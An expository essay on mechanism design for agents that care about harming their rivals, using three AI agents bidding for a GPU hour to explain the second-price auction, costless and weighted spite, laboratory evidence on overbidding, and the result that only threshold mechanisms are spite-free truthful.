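# Truthful allocation among spiteful AI agents

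## Truthfulness, individual rationality and the second-price auction

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write the rules of a group decision when the participants hold private information and may misstate it. Leonid Hurwicz founded the field with papers in 1960 and 1972. Its standard problem is how to allocate an item that several parties want when each party alone knows what the item is worth to it. Most results assume that a party cares only about what it gets and what it pays. A smaller literature allows for parties that also want their rivals to do badly. Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan (2025), in *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents*, proved that even mild spite of this kind eliminates almost every rule for selling a single item, leaving only threshold mechanisms, which offer the item to one agent after another in a fixed order and at fixed prices.

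Suppose three AI agents, A, B and C, work for rival companies and want the same hour on a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI systems. The hour is worth $10 to A, $7 to B and $4 to C. The chip's operator does not know these values but wants the hour to go to the agent that values it most. If the operator asks the agents for their values and gives the hour to whoever reports the highest, each has a reason to exaggerate. The operator needs a rule under which all three report their real values, none of them loses by taking part, and A gets the hour. Economists have had such a rule for selfish agents since 1961. Whether one exists for agents that also want to hurt one another is a harder question, and answering it requires exact definitions.

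### The definitions, tried out on three agents

A mechanism is a rule that turns agents' reports into an allocation and payments. In the model that Aradhye and colleagues use, each agent *i* has a private value vᵢ for one indivisible item and submits a report bᵢ, and both numbers are zero or more. Given the full list of reports *b*, the mechanism fixes xᵢ(b), which is 1 if agent *i* gets the item and 0 if it does not, and a payment pᵢ(b), which is never negative. The agent's payoff is

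uᵢ = vᵢ · xᵢ(b) − pᵢ(b).

If A gets the slot and pays $7, its payoff is 3. An agent that gets nothing and pays nothing has a payoff of 0, the same as if it had stayed out.

Economists accept models in which agents simply state a value, even though real auctions often use rising prices or several rounds, because of the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any game, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone, one can build a mechanism that takes each player's reported value and plays the equilibrium strategy for that value on the player's behalf. If the players report truthfully, the outcome is the same as in the original game. No player gains by lying, because a profitable lie would correspond to a profitable change of strategy in the original game, and in equilibrium there was none.

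A mechanism is dominant-strategy truthful if reporting one's real value is best whatever the others report. It is ex-post truthful, a weaker condition, if reporting one's real value is best whatever the others' values are, provided they report truthfully. The two conditions are equivalent for selfish agents in this model. A selfish agent's payoff depends on its own value and on the reports, and any reports the others make could be their real values. So if honesty is best whenever the others are honest, it is best whatever they report. The conditions can differ when an agent cares how its rivals fare, because a rival's payoff also depends on the rival's real value. Aradhye and colleagues use the ex-post condition.

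Many natural rules fail even that. If the operator gives the slot free to whoever reports the highest value, either B or C can gain by claiming $11. In a first-price auction, where whoever reports the most wins and pays that amount, an honest A pays $10 for a slot worth $10 to it. It would do better to report a little over $7.

A weaker grade, truthfulness on average (economists call it Bayesian), asks only that honesty be best in expectation over the others' values, given a known distribution and truthful rivals. Suppose everyone knows that the three values are independent draws, spread evenly between $0 and $12, and suppose the operator gives the slot to the highest report and charges the winner two-thirds of it. An agent with value v that reports r wins when both rivals fall below r, which happens with probability (r/12)². Its expected payoff is therefore

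(v − 2r/3) · (r/12)².

The slope of this expression in r is proportional to r(v − r), so the best report is r = v, the truth. The rule comes from applying the revelation principle to a first-price auction. With values distributed this way, the equilibrium bid in that auction is two-thirds of one's value, and here the operator does the shading for everybody. With the actual values 10, 7 and 4, though, A pays about $6.67, and had it known the others' values it could have reported just over $7 and paid about $4.67. B could also have done better by reporting just over $10, which would have won it the slot for about $6.67, a third of a dollar less than the slot is worth to it. So the two-thirds rule is truthful on average but not ex post, and it is truthful on average only if the distribution is right.

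A mechanism is individually rational if a truthful agent never ends up worse off than if it had stayed out. A $1 entry fee violates this, since B and C would each pay a dollar and get nothing. Individual rationality implies that losers pay nothing, because a loser gets no value from the item to offset a payment. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) uses a looser version, which requires only that a participant who knows its own value, but not the other side's, should *expect* not to be worse off for taking part. Under that version, a truthful agent can still sometimes end up worse off.

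Anonymity means that the outcome depends on the reports and not on who made them. The rule "A always gets the slot for free" is individually rational, and it is truthful because the reports change nothing. But it is not anonymous, because A still wins if A and C swap reports.

The same rule is not efficient, because efficiency requires that the item go to the agent who values it most. With values of 10, 7 and 4 the rule does this, but with 4, 7 and 10 it gives the slot to the agent who values it least. Aradhye and colleagues use a weaker condition, under which no loser may have reported more than the winner. If there is no winner, the condition holds trivially, so a rule that always leaves the slot idle counts as efficient. The weaker condition makes their impossibility result stronger, because the result rules out more mechanisms.

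### Why selfish agents tell the truth in a second-price auction

In a second-price auction, the highest report wins and the winner pays the second-highest report. William Vickrey analysed it in 1961, and it is often called a Vickrey auction. If A, B and C honestly report $10, $7 and $4, A wins and pays the operator $7, for a payoff of $3. B and C receive nothing and pay nothing.

Each agent in effect faces a price it cannot influence, the highest report among its rivals. Its own report determines only whether it buys at that price.

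| Agent | Value | Highest rival report | Payoff if honest | Payoff after a lie big enough to change the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 0 | −3 |
| C | 4 | 10 | 0 | −6 |

The general proof follows the same reasoning. In his lecture slides, Nisarg Shah splits it into three cases by comparing an agent's value *v* with the highest rival report *p*. If *v* is below *p*, winning would mean paying more than the item is worth, so losing is better, and an honest report loses. If *v* is above *p*, winning brings a gain of *v* − *p*, and an honest report wins. A higher report changes nothing, and a report below *p* loses the gain. If *v* equals *p*, winning and losing are both worth zero. The argument holds whether or not *p* is honest, so the auction is dominant-strategy truthful and not merely ex-post truthful.

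The other properties are easier to prove. The auction is individually rational because an honest winner pays at most its own report, so it cannot lose money, and losers pay nothing. It is efficient because the agent with the highest value wins when reports are honest. It also looks anonymous, since the rule does not refer to agents by name.

Ties complicate that last claim. Anonymity requires that when agents swap reports, they also swap outcomes. Suppose A and B both report 10 and C reports 4. If A and B swap reports, the list of reports stays the same, so the outcome must too, yet anonymity requires A and B to trade places in it. Both conditions can hold only if A and B get the same treatment, and since there is only one slot, neither can have it. A deterministic rule that breaks the tie alphabetically, for example, is therefore not strictly anonymous. A coin toss would be fair, but it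 falls outside the model of Aradhye and colleagues, in which each list of reports leads to a single definite outcome. Giving the slot to C would respect anonymity but violate efficiency. The remaining option is to leave the slot idle whenever the top reports tie.

This wastes an hour worth $10, which an operator could rightly call silly, but it doesn't harm the agents' incentives. The winner of a tie would have paid $10 for something worth $10 to it, so an honest agent is no worse off without the slot and cannot gain by lying to break the tie. The weak form of efficiency also still holds, because leaving the slot empty doesn't give it to the wrong agent. A tie for second place causes no problem. If A, B and C report 10, 7 and 7, A wins and pays 7 regardless of how B and C are ordered.

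In every mechanism that is both truthful and individually rational, including the second-price auction, a winner's own report cannot change the price it pays. If two winning reports led to different prices, an agent whose true value matched the report with the higher price would submit the other one. Raising a winning report also cannot make it lose, because an agent with the higher value would then do better to understate it. So each agent faces a cut-off for winning that comes either from the others' reports, as in the second-price auction, or from a number the operator chose in advance.

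### What the classical impossibility theorems rule out

None of the famous negative results in mechanism design rules out selling one slot to selfish bidders, and the reason is different for each result.

The oldest result concerns voting. *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) confirmed a long-standing conjecture that no significant voting system without an element of chance can prevent voters from gaining by misrepresenting their preferences. Mark Satterthwaite published a matching result in 1975. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) states the joint theorem as follows: with three or more alternatives, the only rule that makes honesty a dominant strategy is dictatorship, where one pre-selected person always gets his favourite. The theorem covers settings without money, in which voters may rank the alternatives in any order. Payments change the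 problem because they make a large claim costly. Nisan's introduction to the field for computer scientists also moves from the general impossibility to the positive result that money makes possible. Selfish bidders also have much simpler preferences than voters, since A does not care whether B or C gets the slot when A does not.

That positive result is a family of mechanisms that Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed in the early 1970s, which includes the second-price auction as a special case. Suppose our three agents are considering a shared data cache that costs $15 and is worth $10 to A, $7 to B and $4 to C. Under the simplest Groves rule, they build it if their reported values add up to more than the cost, and each agent pays the cost minus the sum of the *others'* reports. A pays 15 − 11 = $4, B pays 15 − 14 = $1, and C pays 15 − 17 = −$2, so it receives $2. Each agent's payoff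 is $6, the total value of $21 minus the cost of $15. Since each agent's payoff equals the group's surplus, none of them can gain by distorting the decision. However, their payments total only $3, which doesn't cover the $15 cost.

In general, no payment rule can avoid this kind of budget imbalance while keeping both efficiency and dominant-strategy truthfulness. Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, showed that the Groves family contains every mechanism that combines dominant strategies with efficient outcomes. Holmstrom (1979) extended this result to narrower sets of possible preferences, as long as those sets are smoothly connected. The GPU auction avoids the problem because the operator keeps the $7. If the operator returned the money in equal shares, B could raise its report from 7 to 9, push A's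 payment up to $9 and collect $3 instead of $2.33. The theorem therefore matters to agents that own a machine jointly and have no outsider to take the proceeds.

Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed in 1979 that requiring truthfulness only on average restores the balanced budget, but in their mechanism some participants who know their own value would rather stay out. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that this conflict is unavoidable in trade between one seller and one buyer when each side knows only its own value, the two values are independent, and their ranges overlap, with every value in each range possible. No mechanism can then be truthful on average, individually rational (in the looser, expected sense) and efficient unless an outsider pays a subsidy. If both values are spread evenly between $0 and $12, the subsidy must average at least $2. Without it, the best attainable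 mechanism produces a trade only when the buyer values the item at least $3 more than the seller does, so an owner at $7 and a buyer at $9 do not trade.

The theorem's conditions matter. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which each side has only two possible values and a fixed price works perfectly. Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that efficient trade becomes possible if the parties are sufficiently averse to risk, or if their wealth affects their choices strongly enough. The theorem would apply if B already held the GPU slot and A wanted to buy it. It does not apply to an operator for whom an idle hour is known to be worth nothing, because such a seller has no private value to misstate.

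So the second-price auction does everything the operator wanted, provided an agent's payoff depends only on its own value and its own payment. B's payoff is 0 whether it reports 7, 2 or 9.50. The proof of truthfulness shows that B cannot gain by lying, but it gives B no reason to prefer 7 to any other number below 10. If B is indifferent to A's payoff, it may as well be honest. But B's report is also the price that A pays. An agent with costless spite, which lowers a rival's payoff whenever doing so leaves its own unchanged, will therefore prefer reporting 9.50 to reporting 7. So will an agent with weighted spite, which would even accept a loss to hurt a rival.

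## What counts as spite, and how it breaks the second-price auction

### Costless and weighted spite

An agent with costless spite hurts its rivals only when it loses nothing by doing so. Aradhye and colleagues write this into their definition of equilibrium. Suppose every agent reports truthfully and agent *i* considers some other report. Honesty fails their test if the other report would do either of the following:

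- raise uᵢ, the agent's own payoff;
- leave uᵢ unchanged, raise no other agent's payoff and lower at least one.

A mechanism is spite-free truthful if no agent ever has such a report available, whatever the real values are. This kind of spite is mild, since it excludes cases where B could take $3 from A only by giving C $1. The operator is not one of the agents, though, so hurting A still counts as spite if it enriches the operator.

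An agent with weighted spite maximises

uᵢ − α · (the sum of its rivals' payoffs),

where α is a fixed positive number. Kirchkamp and Mill (2019), in *Spite vs. risk*, use a version in which only the loser of an auction feels spite, and subtracts α times the winner's payoff from its own. They keep α below 1, so that a rival's gain never matters more than an equal loss of one's own.

The two definitions predict different behavior when harming another agent costs money. Suppose the operator charged $1 for revising a report, and a revision would let B cut A's payoff by $2.99. With costless spite, B would decline even if the charge were one cent. With weighted spite, B would pay the dollar if 2.99α is more than 1, which means α is above about a third. When harming A costs B nothing, any positive α is enough. So if a mechanism is ex-post truthful for selfish agents but fails under costless spite,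 it also fails under weighted spite, however small the weight.

Aradhye and colleagues defend the costless version by arguing that shareholders usually won't accept a loss just to inflict a larger one on a competitor. Their opening example is Israel's 5G spectrum auction of August 2020, in which the Cellcom group had to pay 30% more than the Pelephone group for an inferior bundle. Cellcom's chief executive tweeted that its rivals had chosen to hurt it, and a court rejected the company's complaint that the auction's design allowed spiteful bidding. The auction is weak evidence of spite, since the bidders also compete for the same phone customers and may have had ordinary commercial reasons to drain a rival's budget.

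A better example is the combinatorial clock auction, which sells many items by raising prices in rounds and then taking a final set of sealed bids. A bidder can submit a final bid high enough to guarantee the bundle it already holds. If the earlier rounds have allocated everything, any further bids it makes only raise what the others pay, so a company could make them without having to explain a loss.

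The case for weighted spite is that some people do pay to hurt others. Kimbrough and Reiss (2012), in *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, point to experiments in many cultures in which participants gave up money to punish people who had cooperated. The shareholder argument hardly applies here, because those participants were spending their own money. It is unclear how common such behaviour is. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* reports rates of 10 to 40% in earlier experiments, but notes that those experiments rarely made spite costly.

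The shareholder argument is also less decisive for companies than it looks. A board might well approve a loss today that weakens a competitor for years, and someone who saw only today's auction would call that weighted spite.

### How B cuts A's gain from $3 to a cent

The GPU slot is again worth $10 to A, $7 to B and $4 to C. If all three report honestly, A wins, pays $7 and gains $3. If B reports $9.99 instead, A still wins but pays $9.99 and gains only one cent. B's payoff is 0 either way, and so is C's. B's report meets the definition of costless spite, and C could do the same thing, so the second-price auction is not spite-free truthful.

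The slot still goes to the agent that values it most, so no value is lost in this example. B has only moved $2.99 from A to the operator. An operator might welcome that, at least until A starts to adjust its reports.

B can do this safely only if it knows what A will report. The table shows what happens if B reports 9.99 without being sure, assuming A is honest and C reports 4.

| A's value and report | Winner | Price | A's payoff (if B had reported 7) | B's payoff (if B had reported 7) |
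|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | A | 9.99 | 2.01 (5) | 0 (0) |
| 10 | A | 9.99 | 0.01 (3) | 0 (0) |
| 9 | B | 9 | 0 (2) | −2 (0) |
| 7.50 | B | 7.50 | 0 (0.50) | −0.50 (0) |
| 6 | B | 6 | 0 (0) | 1 (1) |

If A's report falls between B's real value and B's inflated report, B wins the slot but pays more than it is worth to B. If B knows only that A's value is equally likely to be anything between $0 and $12, reporting $9.99 instead of $7 costs B about 37 cents on average and costs A about 87 cents. An agent with costless spite puts its own payoff first, and any exaggeration carries some chance of a loss, so it would report $7. An agent with weighted spite might report $9.99 anyway.

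So whether costless spite does damage here depends on what the agents know. Aradhye and colleagues' condition is ex post, so it treats B as if it could see everyone's real value. That is demanding but not far-fetched. Bids leak, and agents that meet in the same auction every hour can learn each other's usual reports. Aradhye and colleagues cite work by Felix Brandt and Gerhard Weiß on how repeated auctions can let bidders infer one another's values.

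Even a well-informed B relies on A not reacting. If A expects B to report 9.99, A can report 9.50. B then wins, pays $9.50 and loses $2.50, while A gives up only the one cent it would have gained by winning. The closer B's report is to A's value, the less A loses by retaliating.

If B sees A's report before submitting its own, A cannot trap it in this way, but A can still protect itself by bidding below its value. *Auctions with Leaks about Early Bids* (Fischer, Güth and colleagues, 2020) analyzes this case for two bidders. A spiteful second bidder that knows it will lose bids just under the first bid. The first bidder then pays roughly what it bid whenever it wins, as in a first-price auction, so it lowers its bid. If both values are uniformly distributed between $0 and $12 and the second bidder is certain to see the first bid, the first bidder bids half its value.

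The operator's average revenue falls from $4 when everyone is honest to $3 when the second bidder is spiteful and the first expects it. The first bidder's average payoff falls from $2 to $1, and the second bidder's rises from $2 to $3.50. The sum of revenue and payoffs falls by 50 cents because the item sometimes goes to the bidder that values it less. The second bidder profits from being known as spiteful, even though no single act of spite earns it anything.

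### Other reasons to report 9.99

We can't tell B's motive from a report of 9.99. B might enjoy winning. If winning is worth an extra $2 to B, whoever its rivals are, the slot is in effect worth $9 to B, and it reports 9 whatever it believes about A. If winning were worth an extra $4, B would report 11 and be glad to win, while a spiteful agent in its position would try to avoid winning.

Risk aversion, a dislike of uncertain payoffs, cannot explain overbidding in a second-price auction. Truthful bidding is a dominant strategy there, so a risk-averse agent has no reason to bid anything else. In a first-price auction, risk aversion does raise bids, because a higher bid makes losing less likely. Spite also raises bids in that format, so high bids there are poor evidence of spite.

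Envy is harder to separate from spite. An envious agent dislikes being behind, so an envious B, with a payoff of 0 against A's 3, would also report 9.99. If B were ahead, spite would still give it a reason to hurt A, but envy would not. In an ordinary auction, where losers earn nothing, envy and spite are indistinguishable under a model in which only losers feel spite, such as Kirchkamp and Mill's.

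Some agents may care about the price a rival pays rather than the rival's payoff. As long as A wins, each extra dollar it pays lowers its payoff by a dollar, so both concerns lead B to make the same report. They conflict when B can keep A from winning. Losing reduces A's payoff to 0, but A also pays nothing, so if B wants A to spend, it would prefer that A win at $9.99. Chen and Micali (2016), in *Auction Revenue in the General Spiteful Utility Model*, allow for several such concerns at once, including the prices competitors pay and the winner's identity and true value.

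Finally, B's owner may want A's owner to have less money next month. This is ordinary self-interest over a longer period. It can justify paying to do harm if the later return is large enough, and it disappears if the two companies will never meet again. Someone watching a single auction between competitors can't tell it from spite, but laboratory experiments can remove it by pairing anonymous strangers.

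### What people do in the laboratory

People often overbid in second-price auctions. *Spite and Counter-Spite in Auctions* (Nishimura, Cason and colleagues, 2007) cites an earlier experiment by John Kagel and Dan Levin in which 58 to 67% of bids exceeded the bidder's value. *An Externality-Robust Auction* (Bartling and Netzer) also found significant overbidding on average. Much of it may be confusion, because overbidding often costs bidders nothing, so they learn nothing from it. To identify spite, experimenters have to vary what bidders know about their rivals.

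In *Understanding overbidding in second price auctions*, Cooper and Fang (2008) gave bidders noisy signals of an opponent's value. Bidders were more likely to overbid by a small or medium amount when the opponent's value seemed close to their own. This fits joy of winning, since a slightly higher bid might then win. They were more likely to overbid by a large amount when the opponent's value seemed much higher. This fits spite, since they could then raise the price the opponent pays with less risk of winning. Because the signals were noisy, some risk remained, and a large overbid could still be a misjudgement.

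Nishimura and colleagues removed the uncertainty about values. They had 84 students at Shinshu University in Japan bid in pairs, and in the main treatment both bidders knew that the item was worth 700 yen to one of them and 800 yen to the other. In the sealed-bid auctions, the low-value bidders bid above their value 49% of the time and the high-value bidders 20% of the time. Across the sealed-bid and rising-price auctions, 39 of the 84 students overbid at least half the times they had the low value.

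When each bidder knew only its own value, the pattern disappeared and bids averaged less than 1% above value. If joy of winning or confusion had caused the pattern, it should have persisted. The result is less clear than these percentages suggest, though. When bidders also knew their rivals' values, the average gap between bid and value was almost the same for both groups, at 20 yen for the low-value bidders and 19 yen for the others, and the most common bid was still the bidder's own value.

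Some high-value bidders also bid below their value, in line with the retaliation that Nishimura and colleagues' model predicts. So a low-value bidder who knew the rival's value still did not know the rival's bid, and could win at a loss. Some students faced the same partner for several rounds, so they could have been retaliating for earlier bids or trying to influence later ones.

Kimbrough and Reiss came closest to testing costless spite directly. In their experiment, 48 students at Maastricht University each took part in 16 auctions, in groups of three that changed between auctions. Everyone submitted an initial bid, was told the highest one, and then submitted a final bid no lower than their first. The highest final bidder won and paid the second-highest bid. Losers could then buy an identical item at a fixed price, so bidders often had no reason to keep competing.

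A student whose initial bid was 60, and who learned that the highest was 100, could therefore raise it to 99 with no risk of winning, which would only make the winner pay more. Of 768 final bids, 383 were below the highest initial bid, and so showed whether the student had used that opportunity. For each of these, Kimbrough and Reiss measured the increase as a share of the largest safe increase. In nearly 70% of them, the student made either no increase or the largest one possible. Of the 45 students who had the opportunity at least once, five always made the largest safe increase and six never raised the price.

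The design rules out several other explanations. Bidders who wanted to win would have bid above 100. Retaliation makes little sense, since nobody could tell whether a high price came from spite or from ordinary competition. Indifferent bidders choosing at random would have spread their bids across the whole safe range. Neither the bidders' own values nor the later fixed price appeared to account for the bids. A high fixed price leaves losers further behind the winner, so envy should have made bidders more aggressive when that price was high, but they were not. The bids also did not depend on how much harm was possible. Kimbrough told Live Science, for *The Science of Spite Explained*, that the finding was accidental, which makes it less likely that the students were acting out what the experimenters hoped to see.

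The experiment cannot show whether anyone would have paid to raise the winner's price, so it provides little evidence about weighted spite. It also cannot distinguish a wish to lower the winner's earnings from a wish to see the winner pay more. Because nobody could lower a bid, the students could help the winner only by leaving the price alone.

Fischer and colleagues allowed such favours in their second-price sessions in Jena, where 48 students each saw a rival's bid in 18 auctions before submitting their own. A random draw then decided whether the informed bid would count. In 449 of these 864 cases the rival had bid too much for the student to profit from winning, and in 443 of the 449 the student bid to lose. The losing bid sets the price, so a student in that position divides money between the winner and the seller at no personal cost. *Auctions and Leaks* (2014), an earlier version of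 the study, reports that about 25% of these losing bids were just under the rival's bid, 21% were close to the student's own value, and 16% were close to zero, which let the winner have the item almost free.

So when kindness costs no more than spite, a fair number of people choose kindness. The shares are approximate, because some bids land near these points by chance. In first-price auctions, where a losing bid affects nobody, 43% of such bids fell into the same three groups, against 61% here. Some people might also bid just under their rival out of goodwill towards the seller, although that seems unlikely in a laboratory.

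Kirchkamp and Mill compared spite and risk aversion as explanations for bidding, using an auction in which the two predict different bids. In a second-price all-pay auction, the higher of two bidders wins, but both pay the lower bid. Risk aversion lowers bids, because a bidder may pay and get nothing. Spite raises bids, except when the bidder's value is high, because a spiteful bidder who loses also suffers from the rival's profit. Kirchkamp and Mill measured participants' spitefulness and attitude to risk, and found that spite explained the bids better than risk aversion did. In first-price auctions, where only the winner pays, risk aversion was the better predictor.

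Their result supports weighted spite more than costless spite. In the all-pay auction, a loser who bids a dollar more also pays that dollar, so a loser can't hurt the winner for free. The evidence for costless spite comes mainly from Kimbrough and Reiss and from Fischer and colleagues, whose participants could see exactly how far they could push the price without winning.

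## The mechanisms that survive costless spite

In the second-price auction, B can hurt A because B's report is the price A pays. An obvious repair is a threshold mechanism, which fixes every price before anyone reports. The operator chooses an order for the agents and a price tᵢ for each agent i. The slot goes to the first agent in the order whose report is at least its price, and that agent pays its price. If no report reaches its price, the slot stays idle. A price may be infinite, in which case the operator never sells to that agent.

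Aradhye and colleagues proved that no other repair exists. Their Theorem 1 covers deterministic mechanisms with non-negative payments that allocate one indivisible item among agents whose values can be any non-negative number. Such a mechanism is individually rational and spite-free truthful if and only if it is a threshold mechanism. Being spite-free truthful is demanding because, for every possible list of true values, no agent may have a profitable or costlessly spiteful lie available when all agents are honest.

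The class includes degenerate cases, such as a single-buyer offer when only one price is finite and the null mechanism when none is. If the operator also requires anonymity or efficiency, only the null mechanism remains.

### An order and three prices

Suppose the operator puts B first at $8, A second at $6 and C third at $3. The values are still $10 for A, $7 for B and $4 for C. If all three are honest, B's report is below its price, so A buys for $6 and gains $4, and the operator never reaches C. The table covers every lie that a single agent could tell.

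| Reports | Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff | C's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | A pays 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B reports less than 8 | A pays 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B reports 8 or more | B pays 8 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| C reports anything | A pays 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| A reports 6 or more | A pays 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| A reports less than 6 | C pays 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

B can still wipe out A's gain, but only by paying $8 for something it values at $7. An agent with costless spite won't do that, though one with weighted spite might. C has no influence, and A could only hurt itself and help C.

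If B's value were exactly $8, B could buy the slot without loss and so deprive A of $4. B doesn't need to lie to do this, because the mechanism already gives the slot to an agent whose report equals its price. A still loses its $4, but B no longer has a reason to misreport, and the theorem concerns only incentives to misreport.

### Why every threshold mechanism passes

Individual rationality holds because an agent pays only its price, and only if its report is at least that price. An honest agent therefore never pays more than the item is worth to it.

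An agent cannot gain by lying. An honest winner's report cannot change its price, so a lie either changes nothing or makes it lose the item and the gain of v − t, which is zero or more. An honest loser whose value is at or below its price would gain nothing by winning. If a loser's value is above its price, it lost because an agent earlier in the order took the item, and its own report cannot change that.

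Costless spite is impossible. The only possible victim is a winner with a positive gain, because everyone else has a payoff of 0 and honest agents never fall below that, whatever another agent reports. Suppose A wins and B wants to hurt A. If B comes after A, B's report makes no difference. If B comes before A, B's value must be below B's price, or B would have bought the item. B can then take the item from A only by reporting at least B's price, which means paying more than the item is worth to B.

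The definition that Aradhye and colleagues give is slightly too loose about exact ties. When no report exceeds its price, the item can go to any agent whose report equals its price. Suppose A is first in the order, A and B both face a price of 5, and the operator gives the item to B when both report 5. If A's value is 5 and B's is 10, honest reports give the item to A. But B could report 5 instead, win the tie and gain 5. The theorem is correct if such ties go to the earliest tied agent in the order or to nobody.

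### Why nothing else passes: two agents

The converse is harder to prove. Suppose that A and B are the only agents, and that we know only that the mechanism is individually rational and spite-free truthful.

1. A loser pays nothing, because the mechanism is individually rational.

2. As before, a winner's price cannot depend on its own report, so A faces a cut-off for each report by B. When A wins, it pays exactly that cut-off. If the price were higher than the cut-off, an honest A with a value between the two would win at a loss. If the price were lower, an honest A in between would lose, and could profit by exaggerating.

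3. The price cannot depend on the loser's report either. Suppose A's cut-off is $5 when B reports 1 and $7 when B reports 3, and let A's value be 10. A wins in both cases and gains either $5 or $3. B loses in both cases, pays nothing and has a payoff of 0. So if B's real value is 1, it can report 3 and take $2 from A for free. To prevent this, A must face the same price against every report by B that lets A win at all. The same goes for B. Each agent therefore has one fixed price, or an infinite one if it never wins.

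4. If A's value is above its price, somebody must get the item. A's price is finite, so B has at least one report against which A would win and gain. If some other report by B left the item idle, B could switch to it and destroy A's gain at no cost. It follows that A wins whenever its value is above its price and B's is below B's price, since an honest B never pays more than its value. The same holds with A and B exchanged.

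5. When both values are above their prices, the same agent always wins. Suppose A wins for one such pair of reports. Changing A's report to another number above its price makes no difference, because A's cut-off depends only on B's report. Changing B's report makes no difference either. B is above its fixed price and still loses, so its cut-off against A's report must be infinite. B then loses whatever it reports, and by step 4 A wins. Changing one report at a time in this way reaches every pair in which both agents are above their prices, so A wins in all of them.

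A is therefore first in the order, and B gets the item only if A's value is too low, so this is a threshold mechanism. Similar arguments settle ties. For example, if A's value equals its price, A must get the item whenever B would otherwise gain from it. If not, A could exaggerate its value and take the item at no net loss.

Step 3 uses spite only to rule out prices that depend on a loser's report. Selfish agents would tolerate such prices, which is why the second-price auction works for them.

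### What a third agent changes

With three agents, B's lie might move the item from A to C. If C gains, the lie doesn't count as costless spite, because the definition covers only lies that raise nobody else's payoff. So a mechanism could conceivably pass the test while giving B a good deal of power over its rivals.

One candidate adapts a rule that Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein studied in *Strategy-proof Allocation Mechanisms at Differentiable Points* (1981). B never gets the slot. A gets it for free if B reports less than 5, and C gets it for free otherwise. B loses nothing by lying, and if both rivals value the slot, any lie that changes who gets it hurts one and helps the other. But the candidate fails because it must pass the test for every list of values. If B's real value is 3 and C's is 0, B can report 6, which takes the slot away from A and benefits nobody.

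Aradhye and colleagues prove that every such candidate fails. They introduce a stronger condition, called extreme, under which no agent can lower any rival's payoff without lowering its own, even if another rival gains. They first show that only threshold mechanisms satisfy the extreme condition, and then that every individually rational mechanism satisfying the ordinary condition also satisfies the extreme one.

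The first part can be proved briefly. A losing agent that lowers its report still loses, so its payoff stays at 0. Under the extreme condition, no rival's payoff can change either. If lowering the report reduced a rival's payoff, the agent could hurt that rival without reducing its own payoff. If it raised a rival's payoff, an agent whose real value is the lower number could do the same by reporting the higher one.

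Now take any two lists of reports on which A wins, and give A the same very high report in both, which doesn't affect its price. Lower the other agents' reports to zero, one at a time. A keeps winning at the same price throughout, and both lists end up identical, so A's price must have been the same in both. (Aradhye and colleagues get there by a longer counting argument.)

The same reasoning shows that, ignoring ties, the winner depends only on which agents are above their prices, and that the winner stays the same if some of the other agents drop below theirs. The first agent in the order is therefore the one that wins when all agents are above their prices, the second is the one that wins when all but the first are above theirs, and so on.

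For the second part, suppose a mechanism satisfies the ordinary condition, but B can raise its report and so move the item from A to C without losing anything itself, with C gaining. If there is any gap between that report and B's cut-off, the point at which B itself starts to win, the gap contains infinitely many reports. At each of them some rival must gain, since otherwise B could use that report to hurt A without helping anyone. There are only finitely many rivals, so some rival wins at two different reports in the gap.

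That is impossible. Suppose the rival, C, instead had a value exactly equal to the price it pays there. C would gain nothing from winning, and nobody else could be gaining either, because C could overstate its value and take the item at no loss to itself. So B's report cannot be above B's cut-off in this new situation, or B would gain. Suppose it is below. Then B loses both here and at its original, lower report, and nobody can be gaining at the lower report either, or B could raise its report to hurt them. But A did gain at the lower report when C's own report was high. An honest C with that high value was losing anyway, so it could have lowered its report to the price and wiped out A's gain without losing anything. The mechanism would then fail the ordinary condition. So B's report must equal B's cut-off exactly, which cannot be true of two different reports.

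So there is no gap, and the report that gives the item to C is exactly B's cut-off. But if B's real value equals that cut-off, B can report slightly more, buy the item at a price equal to its value, and deprive C of its gain at no cost to itself. This is ordinary costless spite, so the mechanism fails.

The operator has to give up exactly the same mechanisms for an agent that would spare A whenever C stood to benefit as for one that would hurt A regardless. This is a little surprising, because the first agent seems much less dangerous.

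### Non-bossiness and serial dictatorship

Because of B's power, the candidate rule violates non-bossiness, a condition that Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein introduced. An allocation rule is non-bossy if no agent can change what the others get without changing what it gets itself. Economists have mostly applied this condition to settings without money, and not everyone finds it well motivated. Thomson (2014), in *Non-bossiness*, points out that selfish agents have no reason to use such power, and concludes that the condition's main merit is the technical one of making classes of rules easier to describe.

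Thomson considers agents who put their own assignment first and look at other agents only to break ties. If they care about the others' welfare, he argues, the natural condition is that a change that leaves an agent's own assignment the same should not affect anyone else's *welfare*. Costless spite is such a case, and spite-freeness is also a condition on payoffs. Spite-freeness differs from plain non-bossiness at exact ties. Suppose A's report equals A's price and everyone else's report is below their own price. A threshold mechanism may then let C's losing report decide whether A buys. This is bossy, but it is not an opportunity for spite, because A gains nothing either way.

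A more important question is whether payments count as part of what an agent gets. *Non-bossy single object auctions* (Mishra and Quadir, 2014) uses a version of non-bossiness that ignores payments. Except when there are ties, the second-price auction satisfies this version, because B's report of 9.99 changes the price but not who gets the slot, but it fails if payments count.

*Nonbossy Mechanisms* (Paes Leme, Schneider and Zhang, 2023) counts them and proves nearly the same theorem as Aradhye and colleagues, who do not cite it. The paper starts from agents with hidden secondary goals. For example, a broker for two buyers must get the best result for each, but may choose between equally good bids for one buyer with the other in mind. Secondary goals can be kind as well as spiteful. If B and C both wished A well, they would report 0 in a second-price auction, and A would get the slot for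 free.

Paes Leme and colleagues show that a mechanism withstands every such goal if and only if it is truthful for selfish agents and non-bossy in both allocations and payments. For a single item, the only such mechanisms that are also individually rational are sequential posted prices, which are the same as threshold mechanisms.

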